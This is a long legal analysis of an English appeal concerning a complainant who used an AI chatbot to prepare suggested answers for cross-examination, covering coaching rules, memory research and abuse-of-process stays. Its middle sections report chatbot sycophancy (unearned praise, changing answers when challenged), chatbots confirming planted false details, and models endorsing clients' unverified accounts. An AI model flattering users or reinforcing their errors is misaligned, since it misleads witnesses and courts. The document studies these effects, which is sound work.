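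An AI-written statement can be improper even when it draws on the person's own account. In *R v Jerome Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, a police officer had given Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for the "most impactful" victim personal statement possible. Such a statement tells the sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. According to Dolan and Hill, Copilot's statement drew on what the victim had said, but the judges thought it read like rhetoric or advocacy. They called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but found that it had not increased the sentence.

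Nothing suggests that C asked for anything like that. A barrister could have helped write a similar summary for a formal statement, which the defence would have read. A summary prepared privately, years after the police interview, for the witness to study before cross-examination is much closer to rehearsal. Even so, a judge who found only a plain summary on C's phone might have seen it as little more than revision notes.

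Counsel's *The only way ethics* treats emotional support and encouragement as permissible, so a barrister could have advised C to have someone with them. The favourable opinion, "strong and consistent", is different because it assesses the evidence. Barristers may make some assessments, such as warning a witness that a court could find a point hard to accept. But a witness also learns from praise which version to keep, and one who has heard that their account is consistent may be reluctant to admit in court that they are unsure of part of it. By itself, the remark would probably be unwise but not coaching.

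The praise may also have meant less than it seemed to, because a chatbot can compare an account only with the material it has. If C had given it nothing but their own recollections, "consistent" meant that the account did not contradict itself.

One of the main dangers in *Momodou*, that a witness might change their account to match what others have said, was probably absent. A chatbot cannot reveal other witnesses' accounts unless someone has given it them, and C was the only prosecution witness, so there was no second prosecution account to match. But C could have typed in what friends remembered or what R had told the police, and the judges did not know what the prompts contained.

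There was still a danger that C would learn what was "required", and a chatbot may increase it. Judge LJ worried that even a trainer who knew nothing of the facts might give the witness hints. The writer of these documents had C's whole account of the night. If a chatbot wrote them, it could also draw on general information about consent law and the usual lines of cross-examination, and so relate C's account to the points the prosecution had to prove. The heading "On Consent and Capacity" suggests that the documents did this.

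### The case for treating it as private preparation

Nobody made the opposite case on appeal, but there is a reasonable one.

The argument that the documents were not coaching starts from the wording of *Momodou*, where Judge LJ wrote about discussions between witnesses, training with "someone" remote from the case, and evidence uninfluenced by what "anyone else" has said. If C's explanation is true, nobody else was involved. C used the chatbot as a tool, much as another witness might write likely questions on a sheet of paper and practise answering them. On this view C was preparing alone, which the ban on training does not cover.

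The professional rules bind lawyers, so they did not apply to C. The Bar Council addresses its note to barristers and says that even their disciplinary tribunal does not have to follow it. The judgment does not mention anyone warning C against using AI.

Calling the documents coaching is also serious, because the Recorder described coaching as "potentially amounting to an attempt to pervert the course of justice". That is a criminal offence that requires intent, so the phrase is harsh when used in connection with someone who may only have been nervous about court. Simmons and Simmons see a real risk that witnesses will turn to AI for help without realising they are breaking the court's rules.

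Courts also tolerate a lot of informal preparation. Witnesses rehearse in their heads, read guides to cross-examination and talk to their families. The CPS acknowledges that a large proportion of witnesses get most of their support around the court date from friends or relatives. Some of those conversations must touch on the evidence. If a chatbot's suggestions are coaching, then so are a relative's, which courts rarely hear about.

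Finally, a broad definition could deprive witnesses of useful help. The Chief Victims Advisor's *Research Memorandum Witness Familiarisation* (2021), an official New Zealand paper, cites studies in which preparation before trial improved the quality and reliability of evidence. It also says that witnesses in New Zealand criminal trials receive almost no training about cross-examination and often struggle to give clear evidence. The CPS tells prosecutors that leaving witnesses to "work it out for themselves" is unfair and unrealistic. Private familiarisation sessions are expensive, but a witness can use a chatbot at home for little or no money.

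### Why the source of the answers matters

The comparison with a sheet of paper fails for the suggested answers in C's documents, because someone or something else had composed them. A witness who practises alone has only their own memory and imagination to work with. A printed guide to cross-examination is also written by someone else, but it gives every reader the same advice and contains nothing about the case.

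The comparison with friends is closer, but it does not help C much. If a friend had written out 24 questions about the night with an answer to each, a court would have the same reason to worry about C's evidence. The answers would still not be C's own, even though the friend would have broken no professional rule and in most cases nobody would ever find out.

The restrictions on discussing evidence aim to protect what the court will hear, whoever might influence it. They have long applied to people who are not lawyers, as *Regina v Arif* and the other cases behind *Momodou* show. The Bar Council expects barristers to warn intermediaries, who help vulnerable people to communicate, not to rehearse evidence with a witness or prompt them with the "right" answer. If a civil court adjourns partway through a witness's evidence, the judge or barrister should tell the witness not to discuss it with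 anyone.

Dolan and Hill read *Gibson* similarly, arguing that the judges were criticising the corruption of the evidence and that AI happened to be the means. Bristows' *Witness coaching 2.0* compares C's case with a 2026 civil case in which a witness was coached live through smart glasses during cross-examination. The judge rejected all of the witness's evidence. Neither case decides what a witness may do alone beforehand, since one concerned a police officer's misconduct and the other concerned help while giving evidence. They suggest that judges pay more attention to what happens to the evidence than to the device.

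This reply is convincing for the answers. It also makes the label of coaching somewhat less harsh, because a court can say that coaching affected a witness's evidence without saying that the witness meant to do wrong. C had not been warned, which is a good reason to treat C with sympathy but does not change where the answers came from.

The reply is weaker for the other parts of the documents. Many witnesses can predict the obvious questions without help, and a summary may contain only what the witness put in. Much depends on what C typed, because if C had drafted the answers and asked a chatbot to correct the spelling, the pages would be largely C's own words. The writer of the introduction promises to supply "suggested answers", which suggests that C did not draft them. The Recorder therefore had good grounds for his finding even though he never saw the prompts.

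### How much the appeal judges decided

After the Recorder announced his finding, Lamb replied that "of course I respect your decision on that part". He added that perhaps the only way forward was for the case not to proceed. He thus stopped contesting that the documents were coaching and, apparently, that the trial had to end.

Paul Jarvis KC, who led for the prosecution on appeal, withdrew only the second concession. According to the Court of Appeal, he "did not attempt to suggest" that the documents were anything other than some form of forbidden coaching. R's barrister, Christopher Whitehouse, had no reason to argue otherwise, because his case depended on the documents being coaching. The three appeal judges therefore heard no argument that private preparation with a chatbot falls outside the rule.

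Jarvis's choice was sensible because he could win without disputing the point. He would also have had trouble disputing it for the CPS, whose own guidance bars prosecutors from discussing likely questions and answers with witnesses.

Lady Justice May said early in the judgment that the documents "appeared to be a documentary record of witness-coaching". Near the end, she said, "The coaching of witnesses in their evidence, by any means, is not permitted." Commentators have relied heavily on that second sentence.

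In English law, a decision binds later courts only on the legal propositions that support its result, each of which lawyers call a ratio. Judges' other remarks may be persuasive, but later courts are free to disagree with them. *Kadhim v Housing Benefit Board, London Borough of Brent*, a Court of Appeal case from 2000, quotes a textbook definition of the ratio as a rule that the judge treated as "a necessary step in reaching his conclusion".

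The judges do not seem to have needed to classify C's documents as coaching to decide the appeal. They reversed the stay because they thought an ordinary trial could deal with the effects of the coaching. If they had found no coaching, the stay would have been even harder to justify. The words "by any means" also come after the judges had allowed the appeal and given directions for the retrial.

*Kadhim* gives a second reason for caution. The judges held that a later court is not bound by a proposition of law that an earlier court assumed without hearing argument on it. They limited this exception to the most obvious cases, and said that very little is needed to show that the earlier court truly accepted the proposition. Someone relying on *FGD* could point out that Lady Justice May quoted the central passage of *Momodou* in full and referred to the documents' "coaching content". An opponent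 could answer that she never explained why a passage about people applies to software.

If a future court treated the classification as a binding ruling, it would be difficult to depart from. The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) repeats the rule that the court's Criminal Division must normally follow its own earlier decisions on points of law. One exception gives the judges a limited discretion to depart from a decision that misapplied or misunderstood the law, where justice requires it. They should not use that discretion against a decision that is carefully reasoned and overlooks no relevant argument. *FGD* contains almost no reasoning on this point, and its judges heard no opposing argument on it, so the ruling would be easier to depart from than most.

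*Momodou* had a similar weakness at first. Both sides had accepted that the training was improper, so the appeal judges had no dispute about it to settle. Their statement of the rule has still governed practice for two decades, because prosecutors, the Bar Council and later courts adopted it. The phrase "by any means" will probably gain authority in the same way. A Crown Court judge who finds a document like C's is very unlikely to hold that it was not coaching.

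According to the law firm Dechert, the Court of Appeal "did not disturb" the Recorder's description of the documents as coaching, and neither side argued against it. Several other law firms make the decision sound firmer than it is. Slaughter and May ask whether a witness who turns to AI for help with cross-examination can be said to have been coached, and write that the court answered "in the affirmative". Peters and Peters say the judges "agreed" that the documents were coaching.

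The sentence means only that using a particular tool does not excuse coaching. It does not define coaching or make every use of AI coaching. In the next sentence, the judges said that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare for giving evidence. That advice covers far more uses of AI than the ban on coaching, but it is milder, since the judges used "discouraged" rather than "not permitted".

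### Six invented prompts

There is no ruling on which individual prompts count as coaching, so the classifications here are analysis based on *Momodou* and the guidance for barristers and prosecutors. They apply to a witness who is preparing for a criminal trial and a chatbot that does only what the witness asks. Chatbots often give more than they are asked for, so a harmless question can lead to coaching.

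Answering "Who sits where in court?" is familiarisation, because it describes the courtroom and has nothing to do with the evidence. The free Witness Service gives the same information and is more likely to be right about the particular building.

**"What should I do if I don't understand a question or can't remember something?"** This is also familiarisation. The proper answer, which prosecutors are supposed to give witnesses, is to ask the lawyer to repeat or rephrase the question, and to say so if you do not remember. The answer would stop being familiarisation if the chatbot also suggested what the witness might have forgotten.

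**"Cross-examine me about a made-up dispute over a broken fence."** This is probably familiarisation, like a barrister's mock cross-examination, if the real case has no similar facts. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses...*, a commentary on the ruling, appears to accept that AI exercises on a neutral topic could count as familiarisation, though the company sells witness training and so has a commercial interest in the answer. A witness practising at home has no lawyer to supervise the exercise or check the facts for similarities. The witness has also chosen the topic, a practice an English judge has called undesirable. If the chatbot already has the witness's account from an earlier conversation, it may bring in details from the real case.

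**"Put my notes about that night in time order."** Whether this counts as coaching is unsettled. A chatbot that only rearranges whole sentences adds very little, but the order can still be an addition. For example, a witness who is unsure whether an argument came before or after a phone call may receive a list that puts the argument first. If the chatbot also replaces "I think it was about eleven" with "at 11 p.m.", it has suggested how the witness should express the evidence, which is much closer to coaching. A witness who has already done this should keep the original notes, because they would show what the chatbot changed.

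**"What will the defence ask me about the messages I sent the next day?"** The law is unsettled, but answering this comes close to coaching. A barrister who supplied specific questions would break the professional rules. But C's documents contained both questions and answers, so *FGD* does not address whether questions alone would be coaching. In *Sarwar*, the judges said that an improper interview fell short of "frank witness coaching" partly because nobody had advised the witness on how to answer. A reply that the messages may come up would probably cause little concern. A reply with ten pointed questions about their wording would cause more, and a follow-up such as "Now tell me if my answers are good" would make it a rehearsal.

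**"Write the answer I should give about how much I drank."** This is coaching because the witness is asking for the content of their evidence on a matter that the jury may have to decide. In a case like C's, heavy drinking may support the claim that a complainant could not consent, but it may also make their memory seem less reliable. A chatbot could easily write an answer that balances the two, such as "I had drunk enough to be unsteady, but I remember clearly what happened." The witness may never have described or remembered it that way. Even if the chatbot wrote only "I don't know how many drinks I had", and that was true, the witness would be taking a prepared answer into court.

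## What rehearsal and chatbots can do to a witness's memory

Lord Justice Judge banned coaching partly because he thought that an honest witness might change their evidence without noticing, and that a dishonest one would quickly learn to improve it. Psychologists have tested parts of this reasoning, first with human helpers and more recently with chatbots.

Lawyers call the danger "contamination", which covers several effects that can occur separately. A false detail may enter the witness's memory. The witness may become more confident without becoming more accurate. They may describe the same memory more smoothly than before. Or they may deliberately change their account to suit the case.

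### False details

Proctor's article on C's case warns lawyers that chatbots can create or reinforce false memories, and cites an early experiment. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 200 adults online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop.

The 50 participants in the control group later took a memory test with no questioning beforehand. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

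Fifty people answered these questions on an online form. Another fifty answered them in a chat with a program that followed a fixed script and did not comment on the answers. The last fifty talked to a chatbot running GPT-4, an OpenAI model long surpassed by 2026. The researchers introduced both programs as police chatbots and instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm the false details. When someone answered yes to the question about the camera, it called the answer correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail.

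Almost all the participants repeated the memory test about a week later. The table shows the average percentage of the five false details that they reported.

| Group | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People in the GPT-4 group reported an average of 1.82 false details out of five, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes wrongly describes this figure as the percentage of people who formed false memories.

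*Proctor* reports that the chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control group had. That is correct for the first test, but a week later the ratio was below two because the control group was making more mistakes. The comparison also combines the effects of the misleading questions and the chatbot's confirmation, since the control group never saw the questions. The scripted chatbot asked the same questions without confirming anything, so it is a better baseline for the effect of confirmation, which was about ten percentage points on the same day. The misleading questions seem to have caused more of the false memories than the confirmation did.

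Such results are hard to interpret. In one exchange, a participant told the GPT-4 chatbot that they were not sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported having seen one. They may have come to remember a tattoo, or they may just have trusted what looked like police records.

Several of the same researchers then tested smaller amounts of misinformation in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025). In the study, 180 people read an article and then either discussed it with a chatbot, read an AI-written summary of it, or did neither. Some of the chatbots and summaries were accurate, and others mixed false points with true ones. Each of the five groups had 36 people, according to Hedrih's (2026) report for the psychology news site PsyPost, *Conversational AI can increase false memory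 formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The group that talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones.

The accurate chatbot is the more useful comparison for C's case. People who discussed the article with it recalled fewer false points than people who used the misleading one, so the content of the conversation matters. But the participants were remembering an article, which is quite different from remembering an event.

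People can also pick up errors just by reading. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report about it, and some of them were given a version with errors. The errors worsened their memory of the incident and affected how they saw it. Two safeguards, actively looking for errors in the report and watching police body-camera footage, largely prevented this.

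C's documents contained a summary of several pages, so this experiment is relevant to C's case as well as to police paperwork. It also suggests that a witness who checks a chatbot's summary sceptically is at less risk than one who studies it as a revision guide. Few witnesses have footage to check the summary against, though they may have a recording of their earlier interview.

These results concern details and do not show that a chatbot could make someone remember an entire event that never happened. The evidence for that kind of false memory is disputed even when people do the suggesting. Chan and colleagues cite a repeat of the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, in which 35% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping centre. According to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, a later analysis of the same data found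 that none of the participants had formed a fully false memory, and that many had described real events or strongly doubted the invented parts. The researchers who reanalysed the data warned courts to be careful with findings of false memories, which defence lawyers often use to discredit witnesses.

In a trial about consent and capacity, however, a detail can matter a great deal. A witness could mislead a jury by misremembering whether they could stand up, even if the rest of their account was accurate.

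### People using a chatbot as they like

Witnesses at home use chatbots without anyone deliberately planting errors. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this ordinary use. Its 28 participants watched a 36-second video of an apparent robbery and, 15 minutes later, were asked to write a witness statement with help from GPT-4. Thirteen used the standard chatbot however they liked. The other fifteen used a version that followed guidance for interviewing eyewitnesses and asked open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, without suggesting an answer.

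An hour later, the two groups scored almost the same on a test of 50 facts, averaging 24.23 in the standard chatbot group and 24.20 in the guided one. Nobody wrote a statement without AI, so the experiment does not show whether either version improved or damaged memory.

In interviews, participants who had used the standard chatbot said they noticed some of its inventions, such as sounds in a silent video. They were less sure about plausible additions, such as the number of people present or the colour of someone's clothes, and tended to blame their own memory. One participant left some added details in because "I just didn't know how to correct it". Another said that if a person starts in the wrong direction, the chatbot "will let you go further down the road".

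The two groups also differed in how well people judged their own memories. In the guided group, people who thought they had a clearer picture of the event generally scored better (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match). Zhou and colleagues found no such link in the group using the standard chatbot, where those who thought their picture was clearer tended to trust the chatbot's output more. The groups had only thirteen and fifteen people, so these patterns could easily change in a larger experiment.

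A chatbot can also help a witness remember, if it asks neutral questions early enough. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested a chatbot that took a brief first account ten minutes after an event. A week later, interviewers questioned all 90 participants in detail. Those who had used the chatbot recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, against 38.2 for those who had given no early account. They did not make significantly more errors, and they did about as well as people who had given their first account to a human interviewer.

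ChatCharlie asked a fixed series of questions based on police guidance and did not assess the account or suggest what to say. The benefit also came from recalling the event before the memory faded, whereas C used AI long after the night in question. The experiment therefore supports using chatbots to take early statements more than to prepare witnesses for cross-examination.

### Sycophancy

Chan and colleagues instructed their chatbot to agree with people. Chatbots also tend to agree with and flatter users without being told to, which researchers call sycophancy. *Proctor* describes these tools as "tuned to validate, not argue" and likely to reassure any witness who asks if their story is sound.

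Measurements from 2026 suggest that this is too sweeping. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, on conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier looked for signs of sycophancy, such as unearned praise or giving way when challenged. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A complainant preparing to give evidence about someone they know might have a conversation more like those about relationships, though Anthropic did not measure witness preparation.

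Other tests produce higher figures. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking only "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers an average of 46% of the time across seven tasks. The experiment measured something different from flattery in personal conversations, so its figure does not contradict the lower one. The paper also notes that phrasing something as a question or a statement can substantially change how sycophantic a model appears. A witness who types "Is my account consistent?" may therefore get a more candid reply than one who types "My account is consistent, isn't it?"

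*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites work finding that AI systems advising on personal conflicts endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic models were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. Participants nevertheless trusted these models more and were more willing to use them again. A witness might likewise prefer the chatbot that is least likely to point out a weakness in their account.

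*DLawBench* (2026), the closest test to legal preparation, assesses models acting as lawyers in consultations with clients. The models sometimes accepted a client's unverified account and then used real legal knowledge to build support for it, so the result could look professional but be wrong.

Sycophancy could therefore plausibly explain the remark in C's documents about "how strong and consistent your account actually is". But the account may have been consistent, and an honest human reader might have said the same. Nobody can tell which it was without C's prompts and the model's other replies.

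Agreement alone would not give a witness any new facts. Its likely effect is to reinforce whatever the witness already believes, including any mistakes.

### Remembering whose words they were

A witness who has read suggested answers may later forget which words were theirs. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of confusion in *The AI Memory Gap*, though not with witnesses. They asked 184 people to think of short ideas for solving various problems and then write a sentence about each, using a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. A week later, the participants had to say which ideas and sentences had come from them and which from the AI.

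Participants did best when they had done all the work themselves. When the idea came from AI and the person wrote the sentence, the odds of correctly identifying the source of the idea were 95% lower. For example, a 95% fall in the odds would take someone from nine correct answers in ten to about three in ten. When the person had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds fell by 86%. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

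C's situation may have resembled these mixed cases, since C supplied something and the writer of the documents turned it into answers. The Recorder worried that a jury could not separate C's answers from the AI's, and this experiment suggests that an honest witness might also have trouble doing so. However, a witness who forgets who wrote the phrase "I felt unsteady" may still remember correctly that they were unsteady.

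### How C's situation differed

Nothing in this research shows that C's memory changed. Most of the participants watched a short video or read about strangers, and the researchers knew exactly what had happened. In the experiments with misleading questions, summaries and chatbots, the researchers also planted the errors. The last memory test took place anywhere from minutes to about a week after the event.

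C was describing something they said had happened to them. They had given police an account years before using AI, and nobody knows what C typed or whether the replies contained any errors.

Some of these differences may have lowered the risk for C, and others may have raised it. People may hold on to a personal experience more firmly than to a video of a shop, and someone who has already given a detailed account has had practice in recalling it. But C was affected by drink and drugs on the night, and years had passed. Zhou and colleagues' participants were most willing to accept additions where their own memories were vague, so any gaps in C's memory might have made C more open to suggestion. The 36.4% from the robbery experiment is therefore not an estimate of the risk in C's case.

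### Confidence and what jurors make of it

Chan and colleagues also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 3. People who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot averaged 1.02 for confidence in their false memories, against 0.475 in the control group. The groups barely differed in their confidence in correct memories. People who reported no false memories apparently scored zero, so the false-memory averages partly reflect how many people had false memories, as well as how sure they were.

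In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' later experiment, by contrast, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, according to Hedrih. Perhaps people become more confident when a police chatbot praises every answer and less confident when a chatbot contradicts an article they have just read, but neither experiment tested that explanation.

The evidence on rehearsal is much older and closer to what C's documents were for. In 1981 Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay published *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*. They staged a theft in front of 80 people who did not know it was an experiment, then asked them to pick the thief from a set of photographs. Some picked the thief and others an innocent person. Someone playing a prosecutor then briefed half of each group and suggested that they rehearse answers to questions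 they might face in cross-examination.

The witnesses who received this advice became more confident that they had picked the right person, but most of the increase came from those who had picked the wrong one. Confidence gave some indication of who was right before a briefing, but it no longer did among the briefed witnesses.

The researchers then showed the cross-examinations of 38 of these witnesses to 152 people acting as jurors. The jurors were significantly more likely to vote guilty if the witness had been briefed. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether jurors can tell prepared testimony from unprepared. The researchers did not ask the jurors to identify the prepared witnesses, but the votes suggest that the jurors did not fully discount the effect of preparation.

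That result weighs against Mr Justice Pitchford's view in *Salisbury* that a confident manner was unlikely to decide what a jury finally thought of a witness. It is also more worrying than a result from an experiment in which a trainer supplies false answers, because here a suggestion to rehearse was enough to produce the effect. C's documents went further by supplying both questions and answers.

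The comparison is limited, partly because the witnesses in the experiment had to identify a stranger, whereas C already knew R and the dispute was over what had happened between them. The experiment also does not separate the effect of confidence from that of smoother delivery, since rehearsal could have affected both. Jurors could not see how witnesses rated their own confidence, so they were presumably responding to how the witnesses spoke or behaved. A jury that knows about the preparation might also be more sceptical.

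### Familiarisation and accuracy

Preparing witnesses without discussing their evidence has had better results, though not consistently. *Evidence in Court* (Wheatcroft and Ellison, 2012) reports the experiment that Soanes describes, in which written guidance made witnesses more accurate. Half of the participants received the guidance, a booklet explaining cross-examination and the misleading tactics that lawyers may use. A barrister asked some participants complicated questions and others simpler versions.

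Medical Xpress' *Guidance on cross-examination improves accuracy* (2010), a university press release about the research, offers the explanation that unfamiliar questions take mental effort to cope with because of their form. A witness who knows what to expect therefore has more attention left for understanding the question and answering it properly.

A later experiment did not find the same benefit. Gous and Wheatcroft (2020), in *Directive Leading Questions and Preparation Technique Effects on Witness Accuracy*, showed sixty people a video of a hit-and-run. Before cross-examination, some read a guidance booklet, some did a rapport-building exercise, and the rest had no preparation. Neither kind of preparation improved accuracy. The style of questioning mattered more, and questions that pushed hardest towards a particular answer reduced accuracy the most.

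The experiment split only sixty people between three kinds of preparation, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, the two results together make it hard to promise that familiarisation will produce more accurate evidence. Familiarisation can still be worthwhile because it makes giving evidence less frightening.

Unlike C's documents, neither booklet told witnesses what to say about the crime. A court could therefore accept the findings that favour familiarisation without accepting that a list of suggested answers would help in the same way.

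### Deliberate changes and cross-examination

None of these experiments tested how much a chatbot improves a dishonest witness's lies. A chatbot could plausibly help, since it can identify a weak point in a story and offer an explanation for it in seconds. The models in *DLawBench* supported unverified stories, apparently without needing a client to tell them to deceive. The concern is therefore reasonable, but these results don't show how often witnesses tailor their evidence or whether juries believe those who do.

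Lawyers traditionally rely on cross-examination to expose lies and mistakes. Valentine and Maras (2011) tested it in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*. Twenty-two students watched a video of a staged theft, either alone or in pairs. The members of each pair unknowingly saw slightly different versions, and after discussing the video they recalled it less accurately than the students who had watched alone. This supports the English rule that witnesses should not discuss their evidence with each other.

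About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students. Students in both groups changed many of their answers, including ones that had been right, and the difference in accuracy between the groups disappeared.

Cross-examination may work better against a deliberate lie. *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* (2015) describes an experiment in which some children lied about a wrongdoing, as they had been coached to do. Cross-examination was more effective than a second round of ordinary questions at getting the truth from these children, but it also led uncoached children to withdraw true allegations.

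## Why the Crown Court judge stopped the trial

After reading the AI documents, R's barrister, Christopher Whitehouse, applied in writing for a stay for abuse of process. His main argument was that no amount of cross-examination could separate C's own evidence from somebody else's. Recorder Hay considered the application overnight, agreed with Whitehouse and stopped the trial.

### When a judge may order a stay

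In a criminal case, a stay is "effectively a permanent remedy", although the word suggests a delay. *Abuse of Process*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, takes that phrase from a 2014 appeal. The case ends without a jury deciding whether the defendant is guilty, so a judge should not order a stay if a lesser remedy would be just and proportionate.

Lord Dyson described the two grounds for a stay, which lawyers call limbs, in the UK Supreme Court's *R v Maxwell* (2010). Under the first limb, a judge stops the case because the defendant cannot receive a fair trial. Under the second, a fair trial may be possible, but holding one in the circumstances would offend the court's sense of justice and propriety.

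The second limb mostly concerns misconduct by the authorities. In *Maxwell*, police had secretly rewarded the main witness in a murder case, including with visits to brothels, and then lied to the courts about it. Ordinary failures are not enough. In *R v Katie Ng & Anor* (2024), a judge in Canterbury had stayed a prosecution over an alleged hammer attack because the prosecution's barrister did not turn up. He said that if he did nothing, he had "absolutely no confidence that the situation will change". The Court of Appeal sympathised with his frustration but reversed the stay. It said that he should have considered each limb separately, and that a judge may not use a stay to punish prosecutors.

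Whitehouse relied only on the first limb, which does not require anyone in authority to be at fault. This was sensible because nothing in the judges' account of the Lewes case suggests that police or prosecutors had any part in the AI documents. The judges in *Momodou* accepted that a third party's actions could make a fair trial impossible even when the prosecution was blameless, though they expected a stay only "in an extreme case".

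The first limb also doesn't require the court to weigh other interests against the defendant's. Lord Dyson said that if a fair trial is impossible, the court stays the case "without more". Once the Recorder had concluded that a fair trial was impossible, therefore, neither the seriousness of a rape allegation nor C's interest in a verdict could have prevented a stay.

That conclusion is hard to reach, however. The leading discussion is in the High Court's *Ebrahim, R (on the application of) v Feltham Magistrates' Court & Anor* (2001), which concerned lost video recordings in an assault case and a speeding case. The judges said that the trial itself can deal with most of the unfairness that defendants complain about. They expected cases where a court could properly find an unfair trial inevitable to be "few and far between". They added that a trial must be fair to the prosecution too, since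 it should convict the guilty as well as acquit those whose guilt is in reasonable doubt.

Under the test that the judges in *Ebrahim* repeated, the defence must show on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that the defendant will suffer prejudice so serious that no fair trial can take place. Judges sometimes describe this decision as more a matter of judgment than a finding of fact, particularly when the complaint is about delay. Either way, a suspicion that the trial might be unfair is not enough.

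Judges should normally decide these applications before any witness gives evidence. That was not possible at Lewes because the documents came to light only after C's cross-examination had begun.

### The case for stopping the trial

Whitehouse's argument was serious, and it began with the fact that C was the only prosecution witness. When a case has several witnesses, a jury can disregard one who was coached and ask whether the others prove the charge. R's jury could not do that. It had text messages that C had sent to friends, but those were not independent of C.

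The suggested answers also concerned the main issues in the case, consent and capacity. Whitehouse told the Court of Appeal that they affected the central part of C's evidence, so a jury could not work out how much they had influenced it. Coaching on a minor detail, such as the colour of a taxi, would have been easier to disregard.

More questions might not help. Suppose a barrister asks a complainant why they left their coat behind, and the complainant replies, "I was too frightened to think." The barrister then produces a document suggesting that answer, and the complainant says, "Yes, but it's also true." The match proves little, because the complainant may have taken the answer from the document, or may have supplied it when the document was written. Unless the police asked about the coat years ago, the jury has no earlier answer to compare it with. The complainant may not know where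 the answer came from either, since people can forget which words came from a chatbot.

Neither a delay nor a new jury would solve this problem, because C would still have read the answers. R could say that the missing evidence was C's unprepared response to cross-examination, rather than a recording as in the lost-video cases, and that no court could recover it. This is probably the best argument for a permanent remedy, although the judgment does not record Whitehouse putting it in quite this way.

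Some earlier decisions gave the argument support:

- One of the cases that the High Court reviewed in *Ebrahim* concerned violence at a nightclub. Police had watched a video from the club but did not tell the defence about it, despite specific requests, and it had disappeared by the time of the trial. The judge stayed the case under the first limb.
- In *R v Evans and Caffrey* (2001), according to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of criminal solicitors in London, the appeal judges said that a trial judge could stop a case in which somebody had truly interfered with witnesses. They had in mind witnesses who gave evidence against the defence but would otherwise have given evidence for it.
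- In *Momodou* itself, the trial judge refused to stay the case against the two men who later appealed, but he withdrew the case against another defendant from the jury. The evidence against that defendant "largely consisted of witnesses who had been ... trained".

The third example helps R most, since R also faced a case that depended on a coached witness. But the judge in *Momodou* dealt with the problem by taking one defendant's case away from the jury, which is a step within a trial, not a stay. *Evans and Caffrey* is less similar to C's case, because nothing suggests that C would have supported R's account without the documents.

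Another Crown Court judge had recently accepted similar reasoning. Mountford Chambers, which represents one of the defence barristers in that case, reported the decision in *Charles Hannaford Secures Stay for Abuse of Process in Multi-Handed Re-Trial* (2026), published in February, probably a few weeks before the Lewes ruling. The judge found that a previous prosecution barrister had coached the complainant, ruled that no direction to the jury could restore the complainant's contaminated account, and stayed the case on both limbs of abuse of process.

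That ruling makes the Recorder's decision look less unusual, though one Crown Court judge does not bind another. The coaching in that case was worse in one important respect: it came from the prosecution's own lawyer, which is why the second limb applied.

A later decision might have helped Whitehouse, but it almost certainly came too late for the hearing at Lewes. In *R v HGF* (2026), decided in April, the Court of Appeal upheld a first-limb stay over missing CCTV footage. *Staying Power* (2026), a commentary from the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row, takes the decision to mean that serious prejudice is easier to establish than lawyers generally think.

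The earlier problems with disclosure and C's late screenshots made the defence more uneasy, and it had some reason to wonder whether it had been told everything about the AI documents, especially without C's prompts. But the full download had at least partly answered the complaint about missing phone material, and the Recorder did not mention the earlier problems in the part of his ruling that the appeal judges quoted. Those problems are a better explanation for the defence's distrust of C's explanation than for why a trial could not be fair.

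The burden of proof was the main weakness in Whitehouse's case. On an application for a stay, R had to prove that the trial could not be fair, and saying that nobody could measure the influence of the documents did not prove that. If a jury could not tell whether C's answers were C's own, that doubt would help R at trial, because the prosecution has to make the jury sure of guilt.

Whitehouse's best reply would have been that a jury might not feel the doubt it should. The staged-theft experiment by Wells and colleagues found that rehearsal can make a witness more persuasive, and jurors might believe a fluent answer even after a warning. That risk is real, but to justify a stay the defence had to show that it would remain serious after the court had done all it could to reduce it.

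### What the prosecution conceded

The prosecution's barrister, Mr Lamb, had essentially argued in his written response to the application that the trial could cope with any difficulties the AI documents caused. After the Recorder found at the hearing that the documents were coaching, Lamb left it to him to decide how to proceed. Lamb then said he could see there was perhaps "only one way forward", which was for the case "to proceed, essentially by not proceeding".

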